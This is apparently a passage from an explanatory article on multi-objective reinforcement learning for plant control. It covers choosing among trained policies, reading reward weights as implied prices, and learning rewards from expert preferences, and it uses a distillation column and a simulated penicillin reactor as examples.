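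Both approaches require planning for several trade-offs before training. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) starts from policies already trained for one objective each. It combines their critics' value estimates to select good actions from stored experience, then trains new policies to imitate those actions. In five simulated tasks, the resulting Pareto fronts were comparable to those of established methods and required 0.001 percent as much new experience. A plant with a single controller for the summed reward would first have to train a policy for each objective.

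### Weight, policy or explanation

An operator could influence the plant's priorities in several ways.

| Means of control | What it changes | What the operator can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a weight | The balance used to choose moves or train the next policy | The value of each move if the old policy continues afterwards |
| Choosing a policy | Which trained controller runs the plant | Test results and component values for that controller |
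| Reading an explanation afterwards | Nothing, unless someone acts on it | Which objective to question |

For an operator on shift, choosing a policy is the best of these options. Engineers can test every policy in advance, including its behaviour near the flooding limit, and the operator can switch back. A freely adjustable weight could produce a controller nobody has tested. The explanation helps the operator judge when to switch, for example when the current policy keeps using extra energy for throughput the plant can't sell.

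Operators need a good display to choose between policies. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends designing a way for the user to select a policy whenever training produces several. Most operators would find a forecast such as "12 tonnes less product and 1,500 kWh less steam" easier to judge than a setting such as "energy weight 1.4". Switching policies every few minutes would make such forecasts unreliable.

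### Weights as hidden prices

Managers usually decide what energy and product are worth, but engineers may set the weights by trial and error. Converting points to money lets managers check those weights. Suppose the column's reward deducts 1 point for every 200 kWh of steam, and steam costs 5 cents per kWh. One point is then worth €10, which gives every other term an implied price.

| Reward term | Points | Implied price |
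|---|---|---|
| Product | +1 per tonne | €10 per tonne |
| Time off specification | −10 per hour | €100 per hour |
| Flood | −1,000 per event | €10,000 per flood |

The column makes about 12 tonnes an hour, so the penalty for off-specification product is about €8 per tonne. The reward also includes €10 for each tonne, whatever its quality, so a tonne of off-specification product still adds about €2 to the reward, before the cost of steam. If reprocessing costs €40 per tonne, the quality penalty should be nearly five times as high. Managers can see this without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

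If steam doubles in price and nobody changes the weights, one point is worth €20, as the table also shows. The controller then acts as if product, quality and floods had all doubled in value too.

Penalties for rare events need particular attention. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and leaving the car parked equally. They could do this for nine published reward functions. Even the most cautious one scores driving as no worse than parking when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. On the column, a penalty of 1,000 points means that the controller would accept an extra flood risk of one in 1,000 to save €10 of steam. A manager may reject that trade-off even though a penalty of "1,000 points" sounded severe.

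The conversion needs at least one term with a known price and does not suit every term. A shaping reward has no market value. A squared purity error has no single price, because doubling the error quadruples the penalty. Training sets the multiplier on a limit, which is also a price. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) notes that a weight is easy to specify when both objectives share a unit. Otherwise, it recommends showing decision makers the range of likely outcomes for several weights.

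### Rewards learned from experts' choices

Experts who can't say how much an outcome is worth may still know which of two plant runs they prefer. In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) used such preferences to improve a controller for a simulated penicillin reactor. They collected 2,133 comparisons between ten-minute segments of recorded runs. An expert judged the difficult pairs, such as those where one segment had more penicillin and the other had more of the microorganisms that would produce it later. Rules based on the expert's earlier choices labelled the clearer pairs.

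A neural network then learned a reward that predicts these choices. If the learned rewards in two segments add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first is

$$P=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A 1-point lead gives a probability of 73 percent. Gerold and colleagues compared this learned reward with a handwritten reward and a hybrid that added a learned term to the handwritten one. The table gives the average score of the best controllers on the handwritten production objective. The original controller scored 96.4.

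| Reward used for training | Best controller | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 106.8 | 105.6 |
| Handwritten | 108.9 | 106.3 |
| Hybrid | 110.1 | 105.1 |

All nine controllers improved on the original and kept the microorganisms below their permitted concentration. The hybrid produced the best single controller but the lowest average, so its advantage is uncertain. When the expert compared longer segments of 20 minutes, two of the best three controllers exceeded the limit, one 171 times and the other 283 times over 100 test runs. The reward learned from these segments favoured a high concentration of microorganisms but did not clearly identify the limit.

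The learned reward is a single number, so it has no components to explain. The expert's choices don't determine the components either, because the formula uses only totals. If one split gives a segment 5 points for product and 2 for safety, another could give it 1 and 6 and predict the same choices. A component critic could learn values for either split, but those values wouldn't show what the expert had in mind.

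The engineer has to build the components in from the start. One way, which Knox and colleagues describe as the traditional approach, is to define energy, quality and throughput as components and use the preferences only to learn their weights. Managers can then check the prices that the learned weights imply. Another way is to ask the expert about one objective at a time and learn a separate reward for each.

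The hybrid reward can be partly split. Its handwritten terms would give bars for penicillin, abrupt feed changes, and the concentration limit, and the learned term would add a bar for "expert preference". If that bar often determines the action, the engineer should ask the expert what it represents and write the answer as a separate component.
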